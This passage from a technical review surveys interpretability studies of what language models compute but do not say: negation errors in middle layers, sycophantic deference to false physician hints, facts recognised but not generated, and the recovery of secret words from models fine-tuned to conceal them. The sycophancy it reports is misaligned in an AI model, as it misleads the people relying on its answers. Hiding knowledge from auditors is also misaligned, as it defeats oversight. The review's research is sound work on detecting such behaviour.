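*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) reports the opposite pattern across 17 models of up to 32 billion parameters. A wrong answer ranked above the right one in the middle layers and below it at the output. The test used 278 pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differed only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. In an invented example, the prompts are "The rules permit cameras, so cameras are" and "The rules do not permit cameras, so cameras are", and the possible answers are "allowed" and "banned".

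At each layer, Deng took the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other for each prompt, and then subtracted the second result from the first:

D = (z_allowed − z_banned in prompt 1) − (z_allowed − z_banned in prompt 2)

If the lens favours "allowed" regardless of the text, that bias appears in both prompts and cancels, which avoids the problem in Liu's lens test. Suppose the two differences are 1 and 2 at a middle layer, and 4 and −3 at the output. D then goes from −1 to 7. Deng calls the largest drop below zero between 25 and 90 percent of the model's depth the *wrong-dip*. D would be about zero if the model hadn't yet processed the word "not", so a negative D means that "not" has shifted the preference in the wrong direction.

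A lens could still give a wrong reading of a middle layer by reversing the meaning of some direction. Deng therefore used a form of activation patching, copying middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and letting the model's own later layers process them. The copied states also made the models favour the wrong answer, but the size of the effect depended on the method. For Llama, the average dip was 0.72 with the logit lens and 0.023 with the copied states. Comparisons between model families therefore need the patching measure. Because the copied states lack the original context, which the late layers may need to reach the right answer, the test shows which answer a state produces without that context.

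By this measure, instruction tuning increased the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters, by 0.182 in the largest. It slightly reduced the dip in Llama-3-8B, so instruction tuning doesn't deepen the dip in every model.

#### Removing the correction

If late layers correct these answers, weakening those layers should bring the errors back. Deng set the updates from the last 15 percent of layers to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98 to 95 percent, so most answers didn't need a correction that late. On a second set of prompts, about who did what to whom, the answer changed on 29.3 percent of the items with the largest dips and 3.4 percent of those with the smallest, as expected if late layers correct these answers.

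Compression gave a similar result. Deng replaced weight matrices in the late layers of small Qwen models with low-rank approximations, which need fewer numbers. The models were three to seven times as likely to change their answers on items with large dips. The dips didn't predict which items failed when Deng quantized the models, which lowers the numerical precision of the weights but keeps their structure. The final margin between the two answers predicted those failures better. This makes it less likely that a large dip merely marks a difficult question, since difficult questions should tend to fail under both kinds of compression.

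Deng also fine-tuned models with a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in the middle layers. Measured by patching, the average dip changed as follows:

| Model | Before | Trained on answers only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |

The penalty cut the dip by 67 and 70 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning increased it. Both kinds of training gave at least 99.6 percent accuracy, so one couldn't tell the models apart by their answers alone. After Deng compressed the middle layers of the 7B model, the version trained with the penalty kept 94.3 percent accuracy, and the ordinarily fine-tuned version kept 87.2 percent. The penalty's advantage was statistically significant in two of the three training runs.

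A wrong-dip could leave a trace of the wrong answer in the key-value cache even when the model answers correctly. Deng's experiments don't test whether such a trace affects later tokens.

### Right answers that depend on the wording

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, also looked for differences behind answers that are equally correct. They took the hidden state just before the answer and measured how far it moved when they changed a question's wording, format, context or language. They used the Jacobian lens to put the layers on a common scale and removed any shift shared by all questions. An item's stability was

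stability = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the remaining movement divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.407 on factual questions, which corresponds to a d of about 1.5. Rephrasing a question therefore tended to move the state further than the typical distance between two different facts.

When Qwen2.5-7B first answered an item correctly, it later answered reworded versions correctly 83.8 percent of the time if the item was stable and 66.3 percent if it was unstable. In one case, a model gave Nickelodeon as the network of the series *Zoey 101*, then switched to MTV in another language, and its hidden state moved towards those of MTV programmes. Larger models weren't reliably more stable. From 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811 while its stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

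These are associations, and they might arise because obscure facts are both less stable and easier to get wrong. But they show a limit of experiments with one prompt per question, because a right answer that leads under one wording may not lead under another.

### False hints from an authority

Models often adopt a wrong answer that someone suggests, a tendency called sycophancy. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three models four-option medical exam questions, each followed by a false hint from a person with a stated level of training. On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, a hint from a board-certified physician reduced accuracy to 15 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 29 percent in Qwen3-8B and 34 percent in Gemma-2-9B. The same hint from a first-year medical student reduced accuracy much less.

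Joswin and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to identify the correct letter from hidden states in runs without hints, then applied the probes to runs with hints. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the physician's hint had changed the answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90 percent to about 5 percent after layer 28. Guessing would give 25 percent. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the right answer.

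A probe that is wrong 95 percent of the time must be picking up some information, and Joswin and colleagues agree that it picks up the hinted letter. This undermines the case for erasure. In the runs without hints, the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to choose, so a probe could have scored above 90 percent by learning to detect the model's choice. Once a hint changed that choice, such a probe would fail almost every time, even if the correct answer were still present in another direction.

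Joswin and colleagues argue that the nonlinear probe rules this out, because it failed too. But that probe was trained the same way, so it could also have learned to detect the model's choice. They found no recoverable trace of the right answer, but they searched only with probes fitted to the states before the hint. Probes trained on runs with hints might find one. Total erasure is unlikely anyway, because Nikolaou and colleagues found that hidden states preserve the input.

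One of the paper's examples also fits erasure poorly, because the hint changed the model's chosen letter but not its medical reasoning. Asked to reason step by step about a patient with diabetes, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that the urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate. It then chose the hinted option, which listed high bicarbonate.

In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), probes could estimate from reasoning models' hidden states how strongly the model favoured the right answer over the user's wrong suggestion. For one model, though, predictions from the text alone were better than the probes' predictions, which is another reason for caution.

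Joswin and colleagues also tested cause. For each question, they took the hidden state with the physician's hint, subtracted the state without it, and added the difference to the run without the hint at the layer where the hinted answer takes the lead. Since

h_without + (h_with − h_without) = h_with

this amounts to activation patching at the last position. It changed 63 to 82 percent of answers to the hinted letter, so by that layer the state at the last position is usually enough to determine the outcome. Adding the average difference over all questions changed no more than 7 percent, about the same as a random vector. The hint's effect therefore depends on the question, and there seems to be no general "trust the physician" direction that researchers could simply remove.

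### Facts that a model recognises but almost never writes

A right answer can also lose without ever having led at any layer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it hadn't come up. They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

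K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Two of the three scores came from the model's output and measured the probability of generating the answer and of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The third came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and the answer. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

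| Answer | Correct | Generating it | "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Across all models and topics, the probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best output score. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. K measures only the ranking, so what Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge of an answer doesn't require the probe to rate that answer as likely to be correct. In the example, the probe put the chance that "Volvo"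 was correct at 8 percent.

The researchers write the answer into the prompt before the probe reads the model's state, so the probe measures whether the model can recognise an answer, not whether that answer was a candidate while the model was generating its own. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples probably had little support during generation. The results show a gap between recognising and producing a fact, but no trace of a rejected candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't test whether the model uses what the probe detects.

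Other studies suggest that probes for correctness often rely on simpler cues. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted whether an answer was right at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features, including the answer's length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did.

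The first objection doesn't apply to Gekhman and colleagues' ranking, because all the candidates answer the same question and so share prompt features. The probe could still be relying on visible features of the answers. In the Volvo example, both correct answers repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a probe that favoured such repetition would also get a perfect score. But this cue would rarely help with questions about who wrote a book, and the probe beat the output scores on those too.

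## Words a model has been told or trained not to say

To look for traces of an ordinary runner-up, researchers first have to find out which token it was. They can avoid this problem by choosing a word themselves, telling a model not to use it or training the model not to reveal it, and then searching the model's hidden states for it. These experiments test how well current methods find a word that the model doesn't write. However, a forbidden or secret word is a special case and is probably easier to find than an ordinary runner-up.

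### Instructions to avoid a word

People who try not to think about a white bear tend to think about it more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tests for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and adds different instructions to prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment."

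Each concept had its own linear probes, trained on separate sentences that did or didn't involve the concept. On the hidden state at the last token, the probes had an average AUC of 0.86. The middle columns of this table give the probes' average score, between 0 and 1, at the layer where a direct ban made the most difference. The last column shows how close in meaning the model's response was to the concept.

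| Added instruction | Last token, layer 3 | Average over tokens, layer 1 | Similarity of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.275 |
| Include white bear | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.395 |
| Do not mention white bear | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.284 |
| Do not mention a large white arctic mammal | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.282 |
| Do not mention flowers | – | – | 0.299 |

At the last token, the effect of the ban peaked in the first few layers and then faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the model represents the concept while it processes the instruction, and that later layers weaken that representation as the model moves towards an answer that obeys the ban.

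The main objection is that the instruction contains the word. At the word's positions, the probes scored 0.80 under both the ban and the request before the first layer, so they can succeed just by recognising the word. Word order may also explain the early peak. In the example prompts, "white bear" comes at the end of the ban, while three more words follow it in the request. If early layers mostly gather information from nearby words, the last token will contain more information about white bears under the ban. This would also explain why the request scored no higher there than a prompt with no added instruction.

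To answer the objection, Ramnauth and Scassellati banned some concepts by description, as in the fourth row. Averaged over tokens and layers, the probes scored 0.55 on these prompts and 0.14 on prompts without an added instruction, so they don't need the exact word. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B gave similar results. But a description of a large white mammal in the Arctic still makes the concept easy to guess, and the prompts without an added instruction have no such description. The study didn't include a prompt that asked the model to *include* the mammal, which would show whether the ban itself contributes to the score.

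On average, the model paid slightly less attention to the concept's words under the ban (0.010 of the total) than under the request (0.012). But one head in a middle layer, head 4 of layer 14, gave them 0.068 more under the ban. Attention weights can't show whether a head raises or lowers a word's probability, so *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) instead disabled heads one at a time in several open models. About 15 to 20 heads, mostly in middle layers, accounted for at least 80 percent of the models' tendency to produce a forbidden word.

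Ramnauth and Scassellati also conclude that the banned concept still influences what the model writes, because responses under the ban were slightly closer to it in meaning than responses without an added instruction. But responses under a ban on flowers were even closer to that concept, so any ban may have this effect. They didn't alter any hidden states, so they can't tell whether the model uses what the probes detect.

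### Holding and avoiding a thought

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, includes the comparison missing from that study. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following a second, unrelated instruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers in the middle of "crookedly".

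The subject almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. Naming it without any instruction put it at the top of the lens on most trials, nearly as often as asking the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the subject gave about the same rate as naming it, so the ban itself seems to have very little effect, which strengthens the objection to the probe results. But when the prompt described the subject as irrelevant to the task, it appeared much less often, though still more often than when the prompt left it out.

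Gurnee and colleagues then told the model either to think about or not to think about each of 40 concepts. When it was told not to, "damn" reached the lens's top five on 82 percent of trials, and words beginning with "fail" did so on 93 percent. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 30 and 17 percent. Neither kind of word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept.

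They tentatively interpret this as the model detecting that it has failed to suppress the thought, but note that the words might be a response to the instruction instead. The concept itself reached the top five in nearly every trial, so they had hardly any successful attempts at avoidance to compare with the failures.

Their best evidence that a model uses the representation of a word it avoids comes from sentences that imply a word without containing it. One described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country in the sentence or some other country. On 63 items that the model reliably handled both ways, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens's direction for the implied word, here "France", from the hidden states:

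- Between 38 and 54 percent of the model's depth, the removal hardly affected its ability to name France. But when it was supposed to avoid France, it became about five times as likely to say it.
- Between 75 and 92 percent of the depth, the removal made "France" less likely under both instructions.

Removing the direction for another word of the same kind increased the failures significantly less. The model therefore uses its middle-layer representation of "France" to avoid saying "France". Trying to suppress a word by erasing it from those layers could make the model more likely to say it. The experiment concerns a word that the model avoids in its current answer, so it doesn't test whether a candidate rejected at one decoding step affects later steps.

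### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can keep the word out of the prompt by training it into the weights. In a design they introduced in 2025, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tune copies of a model, each to give clues about a different secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searched 21 such copies of Gemma-2-9B. It grouped similar hidden states at the start of the model's replies and kept the groups that never occurred when the original model processed the same conversations. This comparison matters because any model might work out the secret word from clues in the conversations. The paper then ranked every vocabulary token by how closely its embedding matched each group's average. In 17 copies, at least one group had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 the word came first. Someone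 who didn't know the word would still have to decide which group to trust.

#### Natural language autoencoders

A newer method describes a hidden state in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives a hidden state h in place of a token's embedding and writes a short description.
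2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and computes a vector ĥ from it.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that bring ĥ close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer still.

If h̄ is the average hidden state, the quality of the reconstruction is

share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8.

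A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies only need to share a code. The descriptions usually got the theme right but often contained false details. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that wasn't in the text. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

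Another experiment suggests that the check is even weaker. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries written by another model, Claude. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced these summaries with implausible statements when training an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. That autoencoder reconstructed hidden states almost as well as a normal one, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

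Secret-word models provide a better check because the researchers know the right answer. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, took four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and used three copies of each, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They generated a description at every position of 96 conversations per model, using autoencoders trained only on the original models. The table shows how often a description named the copy's own word or one of the other two:

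| Model | Own word, all positions | Own word, shared text | Other copies' words, shared text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The last two columns cover only text that was identical for all three copies and came before their replies. A verbalizer that guessed from the text would give the same answer for each copy, so the secret word must come from the hidden states. This is much stronger evidence of a recoverable trace than the probe results on banned words. These results don't give the full rate of wrong answers, because Torrielli and colleagues counted a wrong guess only when it was one of the other two secret words.

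A description can include the right word and still be wrong about where the word came from. For a question about the secret word, one description of the "moon" copy presented the text as trivia about the moon, although the text didn't mention the moon.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, removed even more of the text's influence by describing a difference between hidden states:

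difference = h_fine-tuned − h_original

Both states come from the same position in the same text, so whatever they have in common cancels. In tests with 20 secret words for each of the same four models, the method recovered most of the words. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six secret words it named the word more reliably when they gave it a state from an earlier layer. Its descriptions also named the word far more often when the state came from the start of the reply than from anywhere else. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became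 vague.

### Values behind filler tokens

A model can also work with numbers it never writes. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion), problems such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, but some prompts included a row of dots between the question and the answer. On systems of equations, the dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent.

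To find the intermediate values, such as 74 for tungsten and 6 for carbon, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the second half of the layers at every filler position. They subtracted each token's average probability across problems, so that tokens the lens always favours would drop out, and added up the remaining scores. They then either checked the top two tokens of the relevant type directly or gave the top 50 to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which guessed the values without seeing the question. On problems that the models had answered correctly, the right values appeared this often:

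| Task | Model | Top two tokens | Claude's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter in an unstated name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter in an unstated name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

Some of Claude's success comes from its own knowledge. When Brauer and colleagues replaced both correct numbers in DeepSeek V3's lists with random ones, Claude still identified both in 39 percent of cases, presumably because the lists also contained names of elements. The equations are a cleaner test because their arbitrary variable names and numbers offer no such clues. The lens alone found the value there in 82 percent of cases.

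Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the models use these values. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the cached keys and values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's, leaving the second's text unchanged. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in the second run, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time.

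For sums of two facts, copying the whole row of dots raised the other run's answer by 70 places. Copying only the 12 positions where the lens most often found the first number raised it by 65, while copying the other 41 raised it by 12. Later positions therefore use numbers that the model computed earlier but never wrote. However, those numbers were steps towards the answer, not rejected candidates for the next token.

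### Why an ordinary runner-up may be harder to find

In all these experiments, the hidden word or number matters for more than a single token. A model that gives clues about "moon" needs the word throughout the conversation, and a model that adds two atomic numbers needs both until it answers. By contrast, a runner-up such as "Italy" after "The Colosseum is in" may matter only for the choice of the next token. Fine-tuning also encodes a secret word in the weights in a way that doesn't happen for an ordinary runner-up.

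Researchers have more chances to find a word that persists across many positions. In Torrielli and colleagues' conversations, an average of about 13 to 15 descriptions named the secret word. A runner-up may leave only one position to examine. If an autoencoder named runners-up at the same rate per position as secret words, it would miss 73 to 86 percent of the runners-up that left only one.

It is also harder to show that a method has found a runner-up in the hidden state rather than guessed it from the text. Torrielli and colleagues could give the same text to three copies of a model with different secrets. An unmodified model always has the same runner-up after the same text, so "Italy" can't be tested this way.

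## Whether later steps use the options not taken

An unmodified model always has the same runner-up for the same text, so researchers have to change something to find out whether the runner-up "Italy" matters once the model has written "Rome". They can change the word in the text and let the model continue from there, or keep the text and change the vectors that later steps receive.

### Sampling the other paths

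Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, changed the words. They wanted to find the tokens at which a different draw would have led to a different final answer. Their method, forking-paths analysis, has five steps:

1. Let the model answer a question by greedy decoding and keep the result as the *base path*. At each position t, record the likely tokens and their probabilities.
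2. For each position and each token w with a probability of at least 5 percent, cut the base path off just before t, add w and sample 30 continuations.
3. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation. These answers, weighted by the probability of each continuation, form the outcome distribution o_(t,w).
4. Average over the tokens that could have stood at t: o_t = Σ_w p(w) · o_(t,w)
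5. Plot o_t against t and use a statistical model to look for sudden changes.

Bigelow and colleagues applied their method to GPT-3.5, now a very old model. In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens or so, continuations most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on the same day in 1967. After that, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. When the researchers replaced "Mia" with "Robin", the outcomes were completely different.

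Some forks were less obvious. In one mathematics problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by". Each task had only 30 questions, and the share of base paths with at least one sudden change ranged from zero on a coin-flip task to 63 percent on a task about joining the last letters of names.

The analysis used about a million tokens per base path and was still noisy. If half of all continuations end in one answer, an estimate from 30 samples has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 0.09, so the plotted curve moves up and down even where the underlying probability hasn't changed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took up to 1,000 samples per candidate token, and the curves became smooth almost everywhere except at a few forks, which showed that most of the small movements had been sampling noise.

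Bigelow and colleagues rely on this pattern to estimate outcomes from fewer samples. Their estimator splits the text wherever the outcomes change suddenly, then pools the counts from neighbouring positions within each stretch, giving nearer positions more weight. For Llama-3-8B, with samples at every fourth token, pooling made 30 samples per candidate about as accurate as 100. At the largest forks, pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts. They tested the estimator on two 8-billion-parameter models, using only multiple-choice questions.

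Forking-paths analysis measures how much a choice mattered, not whether the model keeps any information about the option it rejected. When a researcher writes "Robin" into the text, every later step takes "Robin" as input, but a rejected candidate is never an input. If anything, the example counts against later use, because Robin Tunney almost disappeared from the outcomes as soon as "Mia" was in the text. But a trace of "Robin" could have survived in the cache and had less influence than "Mia".

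### Predicting the outcome from a hidden state

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on Llama-3.2-3B to test whether hidden states already contain the outcome distribution, which would make the sampling unnecessary.

In the first, they tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer A. They took 500 generated texts that ended in A and 500 that ended in another answer, and subtracted the average hidden states:

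s = average h when the answer is A − average h when it is not

They added s to the hidden state at token t of the base path and at every token the model generated afterwards. Steering success was the share of ten continuations that ended in A, minus o_t(A), the share that would have ended in A without steering.

They studied four questions and describe one in detail. A book makes a 10 percent profit when it sells for 27.50, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3 percent profit. The model wrote "loss" at token 114 and then answered "3% loss". Steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well before that token and hardly at all after it. Across positions in this text, steering success correlated with o_t for "3% profit" at 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale.

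Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain, but the correlation could arise simply from how odds convert to probabilities. If steering always multiplied the odds of an answer by four, an answer with a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.73, a gain of 0.33, while one with a probability of 0.01 would rise to 0.04, a gain of only 0.03. Steering success would then correlate with o_t even though the vector multiplied the odds by the same factor at every position. The correlation also comes from one answer to one question, and neighbouring positions in a text are far from independent.

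In the second experiment, they trained linear probes to predict o_t from the hidden state at token t, using ten questions. They also gave the same texts to a different model, Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes on its hidden states to predict Llama's outcomes. If Llama's states contained only what any capable model would extract from the text, the two kinds of probe should do equally well. The loss here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true outcome distribution and the predicted one:

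| Prediction from | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| The most common answer every time | 0.85 |
| Gemma's states, layer 8 | 0.19 |
| Llama's states, layer 8 | 0.11 |

Llama's own states did better, but Gemma's states still gave 89 percent of the improvement over the second row, so most of what the probes needed was in the text. The remaining gap may come from computations specific to Llama, or Gemma-2-2B's states may hold less information about any text because it is the smaller model. Comparing Llama with several other models, some of them larger, would help separate these explanations.

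The outcome distribution o_t describes where the text is likely to end up, so even a perfect prediction of it wouldn't show that the model remembers a particular unsampled token. A hidden state could represent "probably a loss" without representing which token ranked second three positions earlier. It could also represent that second-ranked token without containing information about the outcome, since most second-ranked tokens lead to the same answer as the token chosen instead.

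The probes would have to recover rejected options only at forks. Zur and colleagues read the state at token t, after the model has taken that token as input, but o_t averages over all the likely choices for it. At "loss", the target therefore still includes the paths the model had just ruled out. Because forks are rare and o_t hardly changes between other tokens, an average over all positions provides little evidence about rejected options. Comparing the two models' probes only at forks would come much closer to testing for them.

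### Feeding a blend forward

*Soft thinking* includes the runners-up in a model's next input during reasoning, which might help if the model could use them. It blends the candidates' embeddings, weighted by probability alone, as in one version of Zhuang and colleagues' method. Its supporters hoped that a model would then explore several lines of reasoning at once.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tried the method on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Its average score over eight benchmarks was 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points below that of ordinary sampling. To find out why, they had one of the models, QwQ-32B, solve competition mathematics problems and collected about a million steps. At steps with a blended input, they computed separate next-token distributions from the blend, the top token alone and the second token alone. The blend's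 prediction was nearly identical to the top token's and usually very different from the second token's.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most blends contain very little besides the top token. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports that the weights in QwQ-32B's blends had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, the same as a blend of two tokens with weights of 0.955 and 0.045. When the researchers replaced a blend with its top token, the hidden states before and after the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. A model that used both tokens in exact proportion to their weights could give much the same result.

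Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to different predictions and set the weights by hand to 0.6 and 0.4. In the first two or three layers, the logit lens showed words from both single-token runs. In later layers, its top words came to match those from the first token's run and overlapped less with those from the second's. The early-layer result is less reliable because the logit lens often fails in those layers. The later-layer result is good evidence that the second token loses most of its influence even with a weight of 0.4, though some influence could remain among lower-ranked words.

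Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting what follows one definite token. They gave Pythia-1B equal blends of random tokens, and the entropy of its prediction fell sharply in the last layers. Earlier training checkpoints had higher final entropy, and with random weights the entropy stayed near the maximum. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because an untrained network spreads probability widely after any input, and training sharpens predictions on ordinary text too.

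#### Training on blends

Pretrained models have never seen a blend, but training might teach them to use one. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Coconut, a method that feeds the final hidden state itself back in as the next input, on puzzles that require finding a path through a network of made-up categories. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the fed-back states then lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The models had learned to find the answer in a single pass, so they hardly needed the extra steps.

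Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. At intermediate steps, readouts of their states gave most of the probability to the correct next category but a substantial share to wrong neighbours, as expected from a model that keeps several options open. Without the fed-back states, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Part of that drop may have come from losing the number of states, which also indicated which category to name, since the models were trained to name the first category on the path after one fed-back state, the second after two, and so on. Swapping in the same number of fed-back states from a different puzzle would show how much their content matters.

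Reinforcement learning offers another way to train on blends. Tang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplex Thinking*, sample several tokens at each step, merge their embeddings into one input and reward the model for correct final answers. Their method did best in 11 of 12 comparisons. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy in percent was:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
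| Ordinary tokens, no further training | 29.8 | 35.8 |
| Randomised blends, no further training | 31.0 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary tokens, reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 37.7 |
| Merged tokens, reinforcement learning | 31.4 | 41.6 |

The second row uses a method from Wu and colleagues, who add random noise to the candidates' log-probabilities before blending them. Like sampling, the noise often ranks a different token first, so a model can benefit from it even if it follows only one token at a time. For the 7B model, these blends already beat reinforcement learning on ordinary tokens.

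Some of the accuracy improvement may also come from responses finishing within the length limit. Tang and colleagues cut every response off at 4,096 tokens, which is short for hard competition problems, and merged tokens made responses shorter. Replacing the second token in a merged input with an unrelated one would show directly whether the model was using it, but they didn't run that test.

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), which also used reinforcement learning to train models on blends, gives another reason for caution. The best results came from training with blends and then running the models on ordinary tokens, so the models could use whatever they had gained from training without the runners-up in their input.

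### Changing the cache under the same text

Soft thinking feeds runner-up tokens into the bottom layer, which normally receives a single token at each position. In ordinary generation, any trace of a runner-up would instead reach later positions through the key-value cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) changed the cache without changing the text.

They built on Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study that added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to Claude models' hidden states and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In that experiment the injection continued while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues stopped it earlier:

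1. They fixed the first user message and the first reply in advance, and added a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (64 layers) while it processed them.
2. They removed the vector but kept the cached keys and values.
3. They asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and measured the probability of "yes".

With a plain question, that probability was 0.2 percent without an injection and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt also included a document that explained how information flows through the cache and argued that models can introspect, the probability was 0.8 percent without an injection and 39.9 percent with one.

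The logit lens showed a much larger effect inside the model. Injected and normal runs began to differ at about layer 48, and the difference peaked between layers 58 and 62, where "yes" came close to 100 percent in the injected runs. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. A researcher who looked only at the plain question's output would have concluded that the injection left nothing for later steps to use.

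*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) objects that an injection may make a model more likely to say yes to any question, so a "yes" doesn't have to mean detection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked factual questions as a control, and the probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. But the model was almost certain of those answers, and a general shift in the odds barely changes a probability close to 0 or 100 percent. On questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, the increase was larger than on the question about injected thoughts.

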